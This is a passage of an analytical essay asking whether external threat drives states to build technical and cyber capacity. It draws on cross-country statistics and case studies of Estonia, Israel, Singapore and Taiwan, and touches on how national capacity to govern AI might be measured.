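Recorded attacks partly reflect a country's skill at finding them, which can greatly distort comparisons between countries. In an invented example, two countries each suffer 100 intrusions a year. One has a good response team that detects 40 and publicly reports 10. The other has no team, detects 5 and publicly reports 1. A researcher who counts public incidents would conclude that the first country faces ten times as much danger, and may then infer that this danger led it to build its cyber capacity.

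In Craig's data, states with recent recorded incidents had a response team in 91 per cent of the years studied, and other states in 39 per cent. This gap could arise because states with response teams detect more incidents. Craig also found that countries with more cyber defences later recorded more incidents. Better detection would explain this, but so would attackers' preference for rich, well-connected countries, which are also the most likely to have response teams. Using attacks from earlier years as the predictor only slightly reduces the effect of detection, because an agency that is good at detection this year was probably good at it last year.

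Cyber capacity is much less likely to affect how many rivals a country has than how many attacks it records. Setting up a response team does not create a rival, and most of today's rivalries are far older than any cyber agency. The risk is somewhat greater for military units, since a neighbour may see a new one as a threat and create its own. Even so, the link between rivals and military units is the most credible evidence for the threat explanation in this group of studies, and the evidence from recorded attacks is the least credible.

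### What leaders believed

No study in the table measures threat perception directly. The count of rivals comes closest, but it gives the same score to a government that expects an invasion next year and one with an old, mostly inactive rivalry.

A rough measure tends to make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that each step of perceived danger adds 10 points to a country's capacity, but half of the variation in measured threat is random error. The effect estimated by a regression will then average only 5 points, and in a small sample it may not be statistically significant. Calderaro and Craig's near-zero results may therefore be partly due to their crude count of rivals. But measurement error is probably not the whole reason the count fails to predict civilian capacity, since a count of rivals was good enough to predict military units.

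National strategies are weak evidence of how threatened a government feels. Kostyuk and Sidorova note that the Saudi and Qatari strategies both stress the need to respond to threats, but almost any cybersecurity strategy will mention threats, including one that a government wrote because its allies had written theirs. Cabinet papers or budget debates from before an agency existed would be better evidence, because officials would not yet have had an agency to defend.

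### What a test on AI policy would need

National AI strategies resemble cybersecurity strategies closely enough to suggest what a similar test might show. Both are public, dated documents that governments can easily copy from one another. If AI strategies spread in the same way, a country's allies and international memberships should predict the date of adoption better than its enemies do. The comparison is limited because a government may want AI for economic growth as well as security, while the purpose of a cybersecurity strategy is protection.

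AI laws would be a more demanding test than strategies, but a law can also go unused. A better measure of the capacity to govern would be when a government first had technical staff who could test an advanced model, and when officials first had the power to act on the results. Researchers could compare those dates with a measure of what leaders feared several years earlier, accounting for scientific output and allies' policies. Recording military and civilian bodies separately would matter as much as the choice of threat measure, because a country could have a large defence programme for AI and nobody with the authority to question a developer.

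## Estonia: which came first, the threat or the digital state

In the spring of 2007, cyberattacks hit the websites of Estonia's government, banks and news media for three weeks. The attacks made the country famous for cyber defence, but it had started building its digital state years earlier. By then, Estonian schools had been installing computers for ten years, government databases had been exchanging information over a shared system for six, and Estonians had already voted online.

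The attacks therefore cannot have caused the digital state. Fear of Russia still might have, because Estonians had reason to worry about Russia long before 2007. Whether it did depends on why they chose to build the digital state in the 1990s and early 2000s.

### School computers, X-Road and the identity card

Tiger Leap, a programme to bring computers into schools, began in 1997. According to the Centre for Public Impact, its backers included the president, the education minister and the ambassador to the United States, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, who later became president. Carmichael's 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Tartu, *Cybersecurity Governance Responses in the Estonian Digital Governance Model, 2007–2023*, puts the budget at €19 million over four years. The plan was to equip 560 schools, connect three-quarters of schools to the internet and train more than 10,000 teachers.

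In 2001 the government launched X-Road, a shared system that lets separate databases exchange information securely over the internet. For example, if a benefits office needs to know how many children an applicant has, its computer sends a signed and encrypted request to the population register. The register's computer checks that the office is allowed to have this information, sends back only the answer and keeps a record of the exchange. Kattel and Raudla (2022), in *Estonia's radical transformation*, report that more than 2,300 public and private services use X-Road, with over 2.5 billion transactions a year. In a country of 1.3 million people, that is about 1,900 transactions per person, so most must be automatic queries between computers.

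Kattel and Raudla date the compulsory digital identity card to the same year. Its chip holds two secret keys, one to prove the holder's identity and one to sign documents, and each needs a PIN. When someone logs in, the website sends the card a random number, and the card signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The website checks the signature with a matching public key. In 2005 Estonia became the first country to offer internet voting in a nationwide election.

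Estonia's reputation somewhat exceeds its achievement. Drechsler (2018), in *Pathfinder*, noted that Estonia did not top any of the standard rankings of digital government, though it was often in the top five. At a seminar that year, an Estonian government expert judged 10 per cent of the country's digital publicity to be true, while one or two others present said as much as 50 per cent. In a 2022 European Union index, Estonia led Europe in digital public services but scored well below average on connectivity. Kattel and Raudla think the services themselves have changed much less than the way people reach them. The achievement to explain is therefore Estonia's excellent shared infrastructure, which is narrower than excellent government.

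### Why a poor new state went online

Most of the motives historians and participants give are unrelated to danger. In the 1990s the government could not afford large computer systems and had few old ones to maintain. Ministries looked for free, open-source software and worked with small local firms. Kalvet (2012), in *Innovation*, argues that the lack of old systems and the skill of local suppliers helped Estonia avoid several risks. But most of the former Soviet Union was poor and had little modern equipment, so these conditions alone cannot explain why Estonia moved so early.

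Technical skill probably explains more. Drechsler considers Soviet investment in technical training in Estonia, which began in the mid-1960s, a key reason the digital state arose there. Scientists linked to the Institute of Cybernetics in Tallinn sat on the government's first computing council in 1990, and a company that grew out of the institute later worked on X-Road. Kattel and Raudla trace X-Road's emphasis on security to these scientists. Without that detail, X-Road's security in 2001 might look like a sign of early fear of Russia. However, Estonian World's *Starting from scratch* cautions that reliable accounts of the computing infrastructure Estonia inherited are very hard to find.

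Estonia's banks learned to identify customers online before the state did, because they had to know who was asking them to move money. The two largest, Hansapank and Ühispank, offered their systems to the government. *Success Without Strategy* (Kitsing, 2011) calls private internet banking fundamental to the government's interactive services. Swedish and Finnish companies also helped by forming joint ventures with the Estonian state to modernise the country's telephone networks, and Estonian academics made the country's first internet connections to the West through Swedish colleagues.

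Estonia's new politicians were also unusually willing to take risks. Mart Laar, who became prime minister in 1992, later explained, "I was 32, I was young and crazy." Laar's first government is better known for its economic reforms, but Kattel and Raudla argue that the reforms' early success encouraged other bold ideas. X-Road and the identity card date from Laar's second government.

### Turning away from Russia

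Estonian politicians also wanted to escape Russia's influence. According to Kattel and Raudla, parties of all kinds saw computing as a symbol of leaving the Soviet past and opening up to the West. The same consensus supported joining the European Union and NATO.

Perceived threat surely explains some of this. The Soviet Union had occupied Estonia for half a century, the last Russian troops left only in 1994, and countries that join a military alliance usually have a possible attacker in mind. Drechsler adds that allies are more likely to defend a small country they have heard of, and that a digital reputation helps make a country known.

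But people can want to escape a neighbour's influence without expecting it to invade. In 1939 Estonians lived about as well as Finns, but by 1987 Finland's income per person was seven times Estonia's. Wanting to catch up would have been reason enough to adopt western technology. Drechsler's argument is also a better explanation of why Estonia advertises its digital services than of why it built them. Drechsler was writing four years after Russia annexed Crimea, when people thought about the danger much more than they had in 2001.

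Fear of Russia could even have been a reason to avoid online voting, since a government worried mainly about sabotage might prefer to keep its elections off the internet. Finland has a long border with Russia and ranked above Estonia on almost every digital indicator, yet in 2018 it chose to keep its presidential elections on paper.

The wish to leave Russia's orbit therefore counts as threat perception where it explains Estonia's choice of allies, but counts only weakly where it explains X-Road. Cabinet papers from the time could change this judgement. Drechsler noted in 2018 that nobody had yet written a full history of these decisions.

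### What the attacks of 2007 changed

In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, and one person died in the riots that followed. Distributed denial-of-service attacks then flooded Estonian websites with so many requests that the sites stopped working. The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates victory in the Second World War, and the Russian government refused to help investigate them. Such attacks would have done little harm to a country that still banked and governed on paper. Estonia had already learned to use digital technology, which exposed it to a danger that it then had to defend against.

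Carmichael studied how Estonia's cybersecurity arrangements changed between 2007 and 2023. The main evidence is interviews, held between November 2022 and April 2023, with ten officials who had made decisions during at least one of four crises. Carmichael asked what the government did, how it decided and what else it considered, then checked the answers against official documents and news reports. A former president suggested being copied in on reminders to officials who had not replied, which often worked.

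The ten interviewees are a good share of the few people who made these decisions. But some were recalling events from fifteen years earlier, and officials have a reason to remember their own work favorably. They also spoke during the first winter of the full-scale war in Ukraine, which may have made Russia more prominent in their accounts.

The study of the crises also appeared separately, as Carmichael's *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia* (2025). The table summarises its findings.

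| Crisis | Source of the trouble | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, 2007 | Attackers angry about the memorial | National strategy, new lead ministry, NATO centre, volunteer unit, university degrees |
| Identity-card flaw, 2017 | A fault in the chip | Public review of lessons, better crisis plans in ministries |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Disease and ordinary cybercrime | Online schooling and property sales |
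| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | More money, closer help for agencies and infrastructure companies |

After the 2007 attacks, the Ministry of Defence led work on Estonia's first cybersecurity strategy, which appeared in 2008. But it handed the main responsibility for cybersecurity to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, which had good relations with digital companies. The State Information System Authority (RIA), which had much of the government's technical expertise, gained the power to audit other government bodies. The attacks strengthened the civilian part of government, contrary to the pattern in the cross-country statistics.

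Some of the best-known changes began before the attacks. Estonia proposed a NATO centre for cyber defence in 2004, the year it joined the alliance, and Carmichael's interviewees suggested that the attacks won support for the idea. The centre opened in Tallinn in 2008 and offers research, training and exercises to NATO members and their partners. Worry about attack seems to have influenced cyber defence several years before 2007, although there is little sign that it influenced the decisions about X-Road.

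Estonia set up its volunteer cyber unit after 2007. The unit belongs to the Estonian Defence League, a voluntary military organisation. Many of the unit's members work in technology companies, and they can help protect networks in an emergency. This fits Griffith's view that small, exposed states do well by giving civilians a part in defence.

Fear of invasion is easiest to see in the data embassy, servers in Luxembourg that hold copies of important state records. If an enemy occupied Estonia or destroyed its data, the government could use these copies to keep operating. Officials told Carmichael that they had learned from the 2011 earthquake in Japan, where the government lost some data, but they were also thinking of the Soviet occupation and Russia's seizure of Crimea. Estonia had been storing copies of information abroad since 2005.

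### Crises that Russia did not cause

In 2017 Czech researchers found that the chip in about 800,000 Estonian identity cards generated its secret keys in a way that could let an attacker work them out from the public ones. The prime minister told the public six days after the researchers disclosed the flaw, and local elections went ahead with internet voting. The government then suspended the affected certificates and issued a fix, apparently before anyone had exploited the flaw. Taimar Peterkop, who headed RIA at the time, recalls in Global Government Forum's *From digital ID to the coronavirus pandemic and Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* that people used the card more afterwards.

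This was a domestic accident, like the ones behind American drug law, and it is more informative about the capacity to govern than the other crises. Officials handled the emergency well, but they had not found the flaw themselves. They had rehearsed a fault in the card in a national exercise earlier that year, though the officials responsible for the card insisted that such a fault could never happen. Carmichael also cites Arnis Paršovs, who studied how the card's manufacturer managed its keys and concluded that better engineering could have avoided a breach of the security requirements.

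Estonia's close ties between government and business may not help with this kind of oversight. Kattel and Raudla describe a tight-knit elite whose members move between the two sectors, and in 2013 the government hired its chief information officer from one of the country's largest computing companies. Officials with these ties can repair a system quickly, but they may find it awkward to inspect their former colleagues.

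During the pandemic, officials worried about attacks backed by other states but mostly dealt with ordinary cybercrime. The lockdowns pushed more services online, including property sales, which used identity checks from an Estonian company. But few people used the contact-tracing app, and poor digital services delayed vaccination.

The invasion of Ukraine had a more direct effect on cyber defence, mainly by making funding easier to get, although the government had already allocated extra funds in January 2022, a month before the invasion. That August, when officials removed a Soviet tank from display in the border town of Narva, Estonia suffered its heaviest denial-of-service attacks since 2007. The attacks did much less harm than those in 2007, which Carmichael's interviewees credited to better technology, more investment and cooperation with companies.

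Carmichael concludes that crises often speed up plans that already exist. That seems right for the NATO centre, but the study began with four crises and then looked for changes, so it cannot show how much would have changed in quieter years.

### Latvia and Lithuania

Comparing Estonia with Latvia and Lithuania is a better test than looking at Estonia's history alone. The Soviet Union occupied all three countries, which regained independence in 1991 and joined NATO and the European Union in 2004. If anything, Latvians and Lithuanians had more recent reason for fear, because Soviet forces killed civilians in Vilnius and Riga in January 1991 but not in Tallinn.

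Yet Estonia went digital before Latvia and Lithuania. According to figures Carmichael cites, computer ownership in Estonia rose from 5 to 14 per cent between 1997 and 1999, while in the other two it stayed at 6 per cent. Tiger Leap put its computers in schools, so it cannot directly account for this rise, which suggests a wider change in Estonian society. All three countries faced the same danger, so it cannot explain why Estonia moved ahead.

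Nordic help is one explanation for the gap. Sapetkaitė of Vilnius University writes in *e Estonia the leader of timely and appropriate strategies* that Scandinavian support gave Estonia a better start. This is plausible because Estonia is the closest of the three countries to Finland in distance and language. Inherited expertise is a less convincing explanation, since Riga had been a centre of Soviet electronics. The banks and a few determined politicians may have mattered more, but no one has compared the three countries closely enough to say how much each factor contributed.

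The gap later narrowed. By 2021 all three countries were in the "very high" class of the UN survey of digital government, and New Eastern Europe (2021) attributes some of the investment in Latvia and Lithuania to Estonia's example. Emerging Europe says that the two have caught up, but the UN survey does not prove this, because countries in the same class can differ considerably. Still, imitation of a successful neighbour explains the later progress at least as well as fear does, although Russia's conduct after 2014 gave all three governments more reason to invest in secure systems.

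The comparison supports the threat explanation more strongly on cyber defence. Kuus heard in Lithuania that threats drove policy, and Estonian officials give much the same reason for the NATO centre and the data embassy.

### What Estonia would have built anyway

If Russia had been a friendly neighbour since 1991, Estonia would still have been short of money, with trained engineers, ambitious banks and Nordic investors. It would probably have built X-Road and the identity card in much the same form. Its politicians might have cared less about impressing the West, and support for the project might have been less steady. External threat therefore explains rather little of the digital state, though it may explain some of its political support and a good part of its publicity.

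Without a perceived external threat, Estonia's cyber defence would look quite different. The country would still have needed a response team, as most countries do, and its identity card would still have had the flaw. But it would have had little reason to host a NATO centre, put computer specialists in a voluntary defence force or keep a copy of the state's data in Luxembourg. Threat explains much of the form these defences took and some of their timing and funding, but the skill to build them came largely from the existing digital state.

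## Israel, Singapore and Taiwan: whether greater danger brings greater capacity

If external threat builds technical state capacity, states in greater danger should have more of it, and each state should gain most of it soon after its danger rises. The Estonian case could test only the second prediction, because Latvia and Lithuania faced the same danger. A comparison of Israel, Singapore and Taiwan can test both, because they differ a good deal in how much danger they face and in when it was worst.

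Ranking the three states by danger before looking at their capacity makes the comparison fairer. Singapore is clearly the safest of the three. It has fought no war with another state since independence, and Bitzinger (2018), in *Military-Technological Innovation in Small States*, describes its technological lead over any likely opponent as huge.

Israel has fought the most conflicts of the three. Griffith lists eight between 1947 and 2006, and several more have followed. But its neighbours have become less able to destroy it. Colley and Samaan point out in *Facing Existential Threats* that Israel gained military superiority over the Arab states in 1967, and that peace treaties with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994 made an invasion much less likely. Taiwan has not fought a major battle since 1958, yet China has about sixty times its population, claims all of its territory and has grown far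 stronger since the 1990s. Taiwan therefore faces the gravest threat when measured by what each state could lose, and Israel does when measured by how often each has had to fight. Either way, the threat explanation predicts that Singapore will have the least capacity to govern emerging technology.

### Israel before and after the French embargo

France was Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft until June 1967, when it stopped deliveries around the time of the Six-Day War. Many accounts of Israeli technology start with this embargo. Moshe Arens, a manager at Israel Aircraft Industries, said it "will be a blessing to us in the long run", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Says Embargo More Damaging to French Economy Than Israel's Military Capabilities*.

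For weapons, Arens was largely right, though the embargo sped up the growth of an industry that earlier wars had started. *Israel's Defense Industry*, a study for the American Congress, describes a highly ambitious effort after 1967 to enlarge and modernise the country's arms factories. These had grown out of secret workshops from before independence, and by 1967 they could already repair weapons, build them under licence and sometimes design them.

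The effort was also too ambitious at times. RSIS's *Technonationalism and Emerging Technologies in Smaller States* (2022) lists "technology overreach" among the failures of state-led technology policy. Israel, for example, spent years developing the Lavi fighter, then cancelled it in 1987 because it cost too much.

Government support for civilian research has a different origin. From 1950 the government set up separate institutes for products such as rubber, ceramics and paint, to do research for firms too small to do their own. *Government Support of Industrial Research and Development* (Ofri, 1986) recounts that by the mid-1960s officials, companies and scientists agreed that these institutes had done almost nothing for the economy. In 1966, the year before the embargo, the prime minister asked a committee under the scientist Ephraim Katchalski to propose something better. Its 1968 report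 recommended that each ministry dealing with technology appoint a chief scientist with a budget. Jewish Virtual Library's *Breakthrough Dividend* also traces the chief scientists to the 1966 committee.

The most important of these officials, at the Ministry of Industry and Trade, helped private firms pay for research. Trajtenberg emphasises that the main programmes were neutral, in that they funded what firms thought they could sell rather than what officials thought the country needed. A maker of medical scanners could apply on the same terms as a maker of radios. A government arming itself in a hurry would probably have chosen which fields to fund.

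Danger mattered in the background. Katchalski also became the first chief scientist of the defence establishment, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Prof. Katchalski Named Chief Scientist of Israel's Defense System*, so the same person shaped both systems. Ofri writes that civilian research in industry began in the late 1960s as a by-product of military research. Very little existed before then. Israeli industry employed fewer than 900 research workers in 1968, according to American Compass' *The public investments behind the Israeli economic miracle*, which attributes much of what followed to the embargo. Globes' *Startup Nation* describes the embargo and a recession as the two great shocks of the period, and also lists banks, political parties and American Jewish investors as causes.

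Exports of products based on industrial research rose from $550 million in 1978 to $1.05 billion in 1980. Ofri thinks part of the growth came from university budget cuts, which pushed young scientists into companies. Military technology reached civilian firms less easily than the usual account suggests. Vekstein and Mehrez, in *Technology policy and defense conversion in Israel, 1967-1995*, found that defence policy expanded the arms industry but limited the conversion of its technology to civilian uses. The conversion that did occur was mainly inside the arms companies.

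The war of October 1973 had a clearer effect on the army. Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise after Israeli intelligence had misread the warnings. Two scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem then proposed that the army train a few very gifted recruits to develop weapons, and in 1979 it started a programme for this called Talpiot. Its members take a science degree and then spend several years on military research. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, is older than the war but expanded after it. The threat explanation fits this case well, because the war exposed a particular failure and the army built something to prevent another, although Talpiot began only six years later.

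### From the army into companies and agencies

The Israeli army has first choice of the country's talent, because it tests young people before universities or employers can recruit them. Those it sends to Unit 8200 work on real intelligence problems from about age 18 to 21. They then take their methods and friendships into civilian jobs. Many return for reserve duty, up to a month a year, so the army also learns what companies have been doing.

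Griffith gives several examples of this traffic. Avishai Abrahami, a co-founder of the website company Wix, served in the unit and claimed to know more than a hundred people from one generation of it who had built and sold companies. Designers of an electric car needed a way to hold a heavy battery securely and still swap it quickly, so they borrowed the hooks that hold bombs under aircraft. (The company, Better Place, went bankrupt in 2013, for reasons that had little to do with the hooks.)

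Some of this success comes from selection rather than training. Suppose the unit takes a hundred of the country's best young programmers and thirty of them later found companies. If twenty-five would have done so anyway, the unit has produced only five founders. A good test would compare candidates who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, but success stories don't include that comparison.

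The timing of Israel's start-up boom also fits poorly with the threat explanation. The boom took off in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had stopped arming Syria and while Israel was making peace with Jordan. In 1993 the government launched Yozma, a $100 million programme to attract foreign venture capital, and during the decade Israel took in close to a million immigrants from the former Soviet Union, many of them engineers. Military spending had fallen from its 1988 level of 16 per cent of national income. I find it plausible that danger built up the skills and peace released them for other uses, but even then the civilian gains came as the danger eased.

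People moved from the army into government as well. Isaac Ben-Israel, a general in charge of military research in the early 1990s, tried to disable Syria's air defences by breaking into their computers, but failed at first because Soviet factories had built each computer differently. After several years, a unit he set up in 1993 concluded that power stations would be much easier targets, since they ran on ordinary western computers and nobody protected them. The unit then found that Israel was the only country in the region that depended on such computers.

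Ben-Israel wrote to the prime minister about this at the end of the decade. In 2002 the government created a unit inside the Shin Bet, the internal security service, to protect vital computer systems in selected organisations. It exempted some organisations, including financial firms, because foreign investors might not want a security service involved in their business.

No enemy had yet attacked Israel in this way. Israeli officers who had studied how to attack others this way gave the warning, and the country was exposed only because it already used computers so widely. Estonia's experience in 2007 was similar, except that the attack came first.

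Israel then took a long time to protect everyone else. It set up a civilian cyber bureau under the prime minister in 2012 and a separate authority, which ran the national response team, in 2015. The government did not combine these with the Shin Bet unit in a single directorate until 2017. If danger determined how quickly a state acts, Israel should not have needed two decades, since it had understood the problem in the 1990s.

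Israel's civilian technology policy has also been patchy. In January 2024 INSS, an Israeli security research institute, complained that Israel, unlike most advanced countries, had no national plan for the technological rivalry between the great powers (INSS, 2024). Military technology policy looks less patchy. *The Global Chip War is Another Critical Front* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2025) records that in December 2025 the ministry announced a programme worth hundreds of millions of shekels for thermal sensors.

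### Singapore after separation

Singapore left Malaysia in 1965 with hardly any army and no natural resources. Its government asked India, Egypt and Britain to help it build an army. All three declined, but Israel agreed. Officials called the Israeli advisers Mexicans to avoid provoking Singapore's Muslim neighbours. Conscription began in 1967.

The following January, Britain announced that it would close its military bases in Singapore by 1971. The bases had protected the country and provided about a fifth of its income, so the withdrawal made it both poorer and less safe, as the American aid cuts had done in Taiwan and South Korea. The government turned the naval dockyard into a commercial shipyard and worked much harder to attract foreign manufacturers. But the agency that did this work, the Economic Development Board, had been set up in 1961, when Singapore was still under British rule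 and its leaders were worried mainly about unemployment.

Singapore's first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, compared the country's defence to a poisonous shrimp, which a larger fish can eat but will regret eating. As the armed forces improved, planners compared it instead to a porcupine, which a predator cannot swallow.

In 1984 Singapore introduced Total Defence, a policy that gives every part of society a role in defending the country. It drew on Swedish and Swiss models and had five parts: military, civil, economic, social and psychological. Economic defence, for example, asks firms to plan how they would keep working in a crisis, and psychological defence tries to maintain people's commitment to the country. The government added digital defence in 2019. The original policy did not follow a rise in danger, since by 1984 the British had been gone for over a decade and relations with Indonesia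 had improved greatly. It may still reflect the memory of the 1960s, which the government has worked hard to keep alive.

Singapore's main technology bodies came later or had other purposes, and they did not follow a military shock. The National Computer Board, founded in 1981, brought computers into the civil service and promoted a computer industry when labour was scarce. GovTech, founded in 2016, employs engineers inside government to build services such as Singpass, the login residents use to deal with public agencies.

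Singapore moved slowly on cybersecurity, where the threat explanation ought to fit better. It published a plan in 2005 and set up an authority for critical systems in 2009, but one official Griffith interviewed in 2019 could only suppose that the authority had done something. Serious effort began around 2013, when a hacker calling himself "The Messiah" attacked government websites. Singapore created the Cyber Security Agency in 2015. A Singaporean security expert told Griffith that the country was late because it could wait, whereas Israel had a pressing threat.

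That is good evidence that danger affects timing. But being late turned out to be an advantage. Israeli experts had advised Singapore to create a single civilian agency, and it did so two years before Israel managed to. One interviewee described the difference in temperament by saying, "If Israel is herding cats, Singapore is herding sheep." Another called Singapore's method "control c and control v", and the country's 2016 national strategy has the same four priorities as Israel's.

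Fear of disorder has also given Singapore's officials power over technology companies. A 2019 law lets the government order online platforms to correct or remove statements it considers false, and a company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Griffith traces the law to the social and psychological parts of Total Defence. This authority over companies is real, but using it takes little technical skill, and critics object that it lets ministers decide what counts as true. I would count the law only partly towards the capacity to govern, because it mainly affects what people can say, not how well officials understand the platforms.

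### Scholarships and salaries

Singapore's way of recruiting officials is a strong alternative to threat as an explanation for its capacity. Each year the government offers some of the best school leavers scholarships that pay for a degree, often at a leading foreign university. In return they must work for the government for several years. Ministries then move the most promising from post to post, so someone in their thirties may already have worked on housing, defence and trade.

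It also pays senior officials very well. In 1994 the government tied the salaries of ministers and top officials to those of the highest earners in private professions. A 2012 review cut these salaries, but a newly appointed minister still earned about S$1.1 million a year. Since then, the benchmark has been 60 per cent of the median income of the thousand highest-earning citizens.

Pay at this level is directly relevant to the capacity to govern. In 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration kept losing doctors to the companies it supervised, and governments trying to keep people who understand software have the same problem. High pay for ministers does not guarantee high pay for engineers, but it makes it easier for a government to argue that technical staff should earn what companies would offer them.

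Competition for staff explains the timing of Singapore's government pay rises better than fear for the country's survival does. The pay rule came in 1994, when Singapore was safe and prosperous, and the immediate worry was that private salaries were rising faster than public ones. The scholarships go back to colonial times. Fear may still have helped persuade voters to accept such salaries, since Singapore's leaders have often argued that so small and exposed a country cannot survive a mediocre government. A safe country that copied the system would probably get much of the benefit.

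### Need, choice and culture

Bitzinger compared how far Israel and Singapore have developed original weapons. Both have small populations, no room to retreat, conscript armies, well-educated workers and state support for arms firms. Yet Israel has produced advanced drones, the Iron Dome system for shooting down short-range rockets, and Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles against incoming missiles. Singapore mostly makes small arms, light armoured vehicles and ships, or adapts foreign designs.

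Bitzinger's main explanation is that "Israel innovates because it has to", while Singapore mostly does so because it wants to. Israel must keep ahead of enemies who are also adapting, so it spends more on military research and starts crash programmes when a new danger appears. Singapore's neighbours are well behind it and seem unlikely to catch up soon.

The second explanation is culture. Israelis are informal, argue with their superiors and are comfortable improvising. Singapore is hierarchical, and the managers of its large state-owned firms have good reasons to avoid risk.

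Comparing only Israel and Singapore cannot show whether danger or informal culture explains the difference, because Israel faces more danger and also has the more informal culture. The two causes may also be connected, as Bitzinger thinks a shared sense of insecurity helps Israelis exchange ideas freely. Scarcity does not explain the difference, because Singapore has even less land than Israel and no more oil, although *Israel’s innovation as a main pillar of defence planning* names scarcity and a "no choice" mentality among the drivers of Israeli innovation.

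Taiwan's case considerably weakens the argument from need, which implies that the island should have devoted all it could to its defence as China grew stronger. Colley and Samaan show that its military spending instead fell from about 5 per cent of national income in 1988 to barely 2 per cent in 2021, when Israel was spending 5.1 per cent. The share kept falling during and after the crisis of 1995 and 1996, when Chinese missile exercises effectively blockaded Taiwan.

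Taiwan also kept buying tanks, large warships and fighter jets, many of which China could probably destroy early in a war. In 2017 Admiral Lee Hsi-ming, then chief of the general staff, proposed a defence that would target an invading force's weakest points. The plan reportedly fell out of favour soon after he retired. Colley and Samaan find this puzzling, and it doesn't fit the expectation that danger produces effort. Reliance on the United States may partly explain it, but Israel receives much more American military aid than Taiwan and has still adapted faster.

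A country's ability to invent weapons is a poor guide to how well its government can oversee technology. Regulators usually need to find out what has worked elsewhere and apply it firmly rather than invent something new, and Singapore is better at this than Israel.

### Taiwan's chips and its lost recognition

Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and its formal relations with Japan in 1972 and the United States in 1979. In the same decade it began building the semiconductor industry on which much of the world now depends. DIGITIMES says the industry took root in a time of turmoil, and Taiwan Today (2010) says political and economic setbacks led the government to reconsider the whole structure of the economy.

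The government took the first step in 1973, when it combined three research centres into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). ITRI started with 400 employees and worked mainly on turning other people's inventions into products that local firms could make. The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* describes it as a bridge between foreign laboratories and Taiwanese factories.

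Chiang Ching-kuo, who by then effectively led the country, wanted a "technical breakthrough", according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s* (2024). The head of the telecommunications authority discussed what it might be with Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese American engineer who had worked at the American electronics company RCA. Over breakfast in Taipei in February 1974, they and a few others persuaded the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, to buy the technology for making chips. RCA trained ITRI's engineers in the United States. They returned to a pilot factory that became the basis of Taiwan's first chip company in 1980, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* TSMC, now the most important chip manufacturer in the world, followed in 1987.

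Fear probably made the government more willing to take the risk. Taiwan had to worry about whether countries that no longer recognised it would still trade with it or sell it weapons. But the early chips went into electronic watches, which suggests that officials were thinking more about exports than about war. The idea that chips would protect Taiwan because the world needed them became popular only after 2000, so it cannot explain a decision made in 1974.

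Expertise accounts for much of Taiwan's success. Eleven of its first fourteen economics ministers had degrees in science or engineering. Its institutions came from the United States as much as from Taiwan. From 1979, a group led by American executives, including former heads of research and business at Texas Instruments and IBM, advised the cabinet on technology. K. T. Li, the official behind the Hsinchu science park, asked the Stanford engineer Frederick Terman how to copy Silicon Valley.

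Threat may have helped create that expertise. According to the National Academies, the Kuomintang's leaders concluded after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 that their survival depended on a professional, highly educated bureaucracy. But the party remained corrupt until it fled to Taiwan in 1949, so the lesson took a long time to have any effect. Conscription had a more direct effect. At one time the defence ministry assigned about 400 soldiers a year to ITRI, where they worked for at least four years instead of doing ordinary service. About 70 per cent of them had graduated from Taiwan's leading universities.

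Israel and Taiwan both used the draft to supply technical staff. Danger explains why both countries had a draft, but not why Israel sent its best recruits to intelligence units while Taiwan sent some of its best to a civilian laboratory.

The same officials, under the same threat, also made mistakes. In 1982 they gave priority to biotechnology, and thirty years later the results were modest for the money spent. The threat also did not protect the institute from ordinary politics. In 1994, the year before China's missile exercises began, legislators halved its budget because they thought it was subsidising companies that no longer needed help.

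### The same danger under two presidents

Taiwan's cyber defence depended heavily on who was in power. After hackers in China and Taiwan attacked each other's websites in 1999, the government set up a taskforce in 2001 to protect its networks and critical infrastructure, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Nexus of Cybersecurity and National Security* (2024). The threat explanation predicts this sequence of a visible attack followed by a defensive body. The government has since run a series of four-year programmes, the seventh of which covers 2025 to 2028, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cyber Security Policies and Regulations*.

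Ma Ying-jeou, president from 2008 to 2016, sought closer relations with China. The taskforce continued under him, but its secretariat was only temporary and Taiwan had no cybersecurity law. Tsai Ing-wen, who succeeded Ma in May 2016, was much more suspicious of China. By August the secretariat had become a permanent department. Tsai also raised the cybersecurity budget from about $48 million to $119 million, according to *Analyzing Taiwan's Readiness and Response to PRC Offensive Cyber Operations*. Her government adopted the slogan "information security is national security" (*Government Seeks to Thwart Cyber Threats*, Taiwan Business TOPICS, 2018).

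China's armed forces grew throughout both presidencies, so measured danger cannot explain such a sudden change in 2016. Threat perception can, because the two presidents disagreed about how dangerous China was. Perception is probably not the whole explanation, since they also belonged to rival parties with different ideas about industry, and Tsai wanted a home-grown cybersecurity sector partly for economic reasons. Still, Taiwan is the clearest case of the three in which capacity followed leaders' perception of danger rather than measured danger.

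### Why the digital ministry came only in 2022

Taiwan was a major technology producer for decades before it created a digital ministry. It waited partly because other bodies were already doing the work. The minister for digital policy, Audrey Tang, had a small office without a ministry's staff or budget. Tang met regularly with the heads of the science ministry and the national planning council to keep their policies consistent. Tang told Taiwan Business TOPICS (2020) that a ministry with a digital proposal sometimes had to write a separate version for each of three bodies. The arrangement was wasteful, but Taiwan's early response to COVID-19 showed that it could work.

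Politicians also disagreed about what the new body was for. A former Kuomintang premier wanted it to modernise existing ministries, while Tsai's plan focused more on private industry. Software companies had lobbied for years for an agency that would help them grow. An Uber executive who co-chaired the American Chamber of Commerce's digital committee said, "We emphasize 'development,' not 'management' of Taiwan's digital economy." Companies were therefore among the strongest supporters of a digital agency, as long as it did not regulate them too much.

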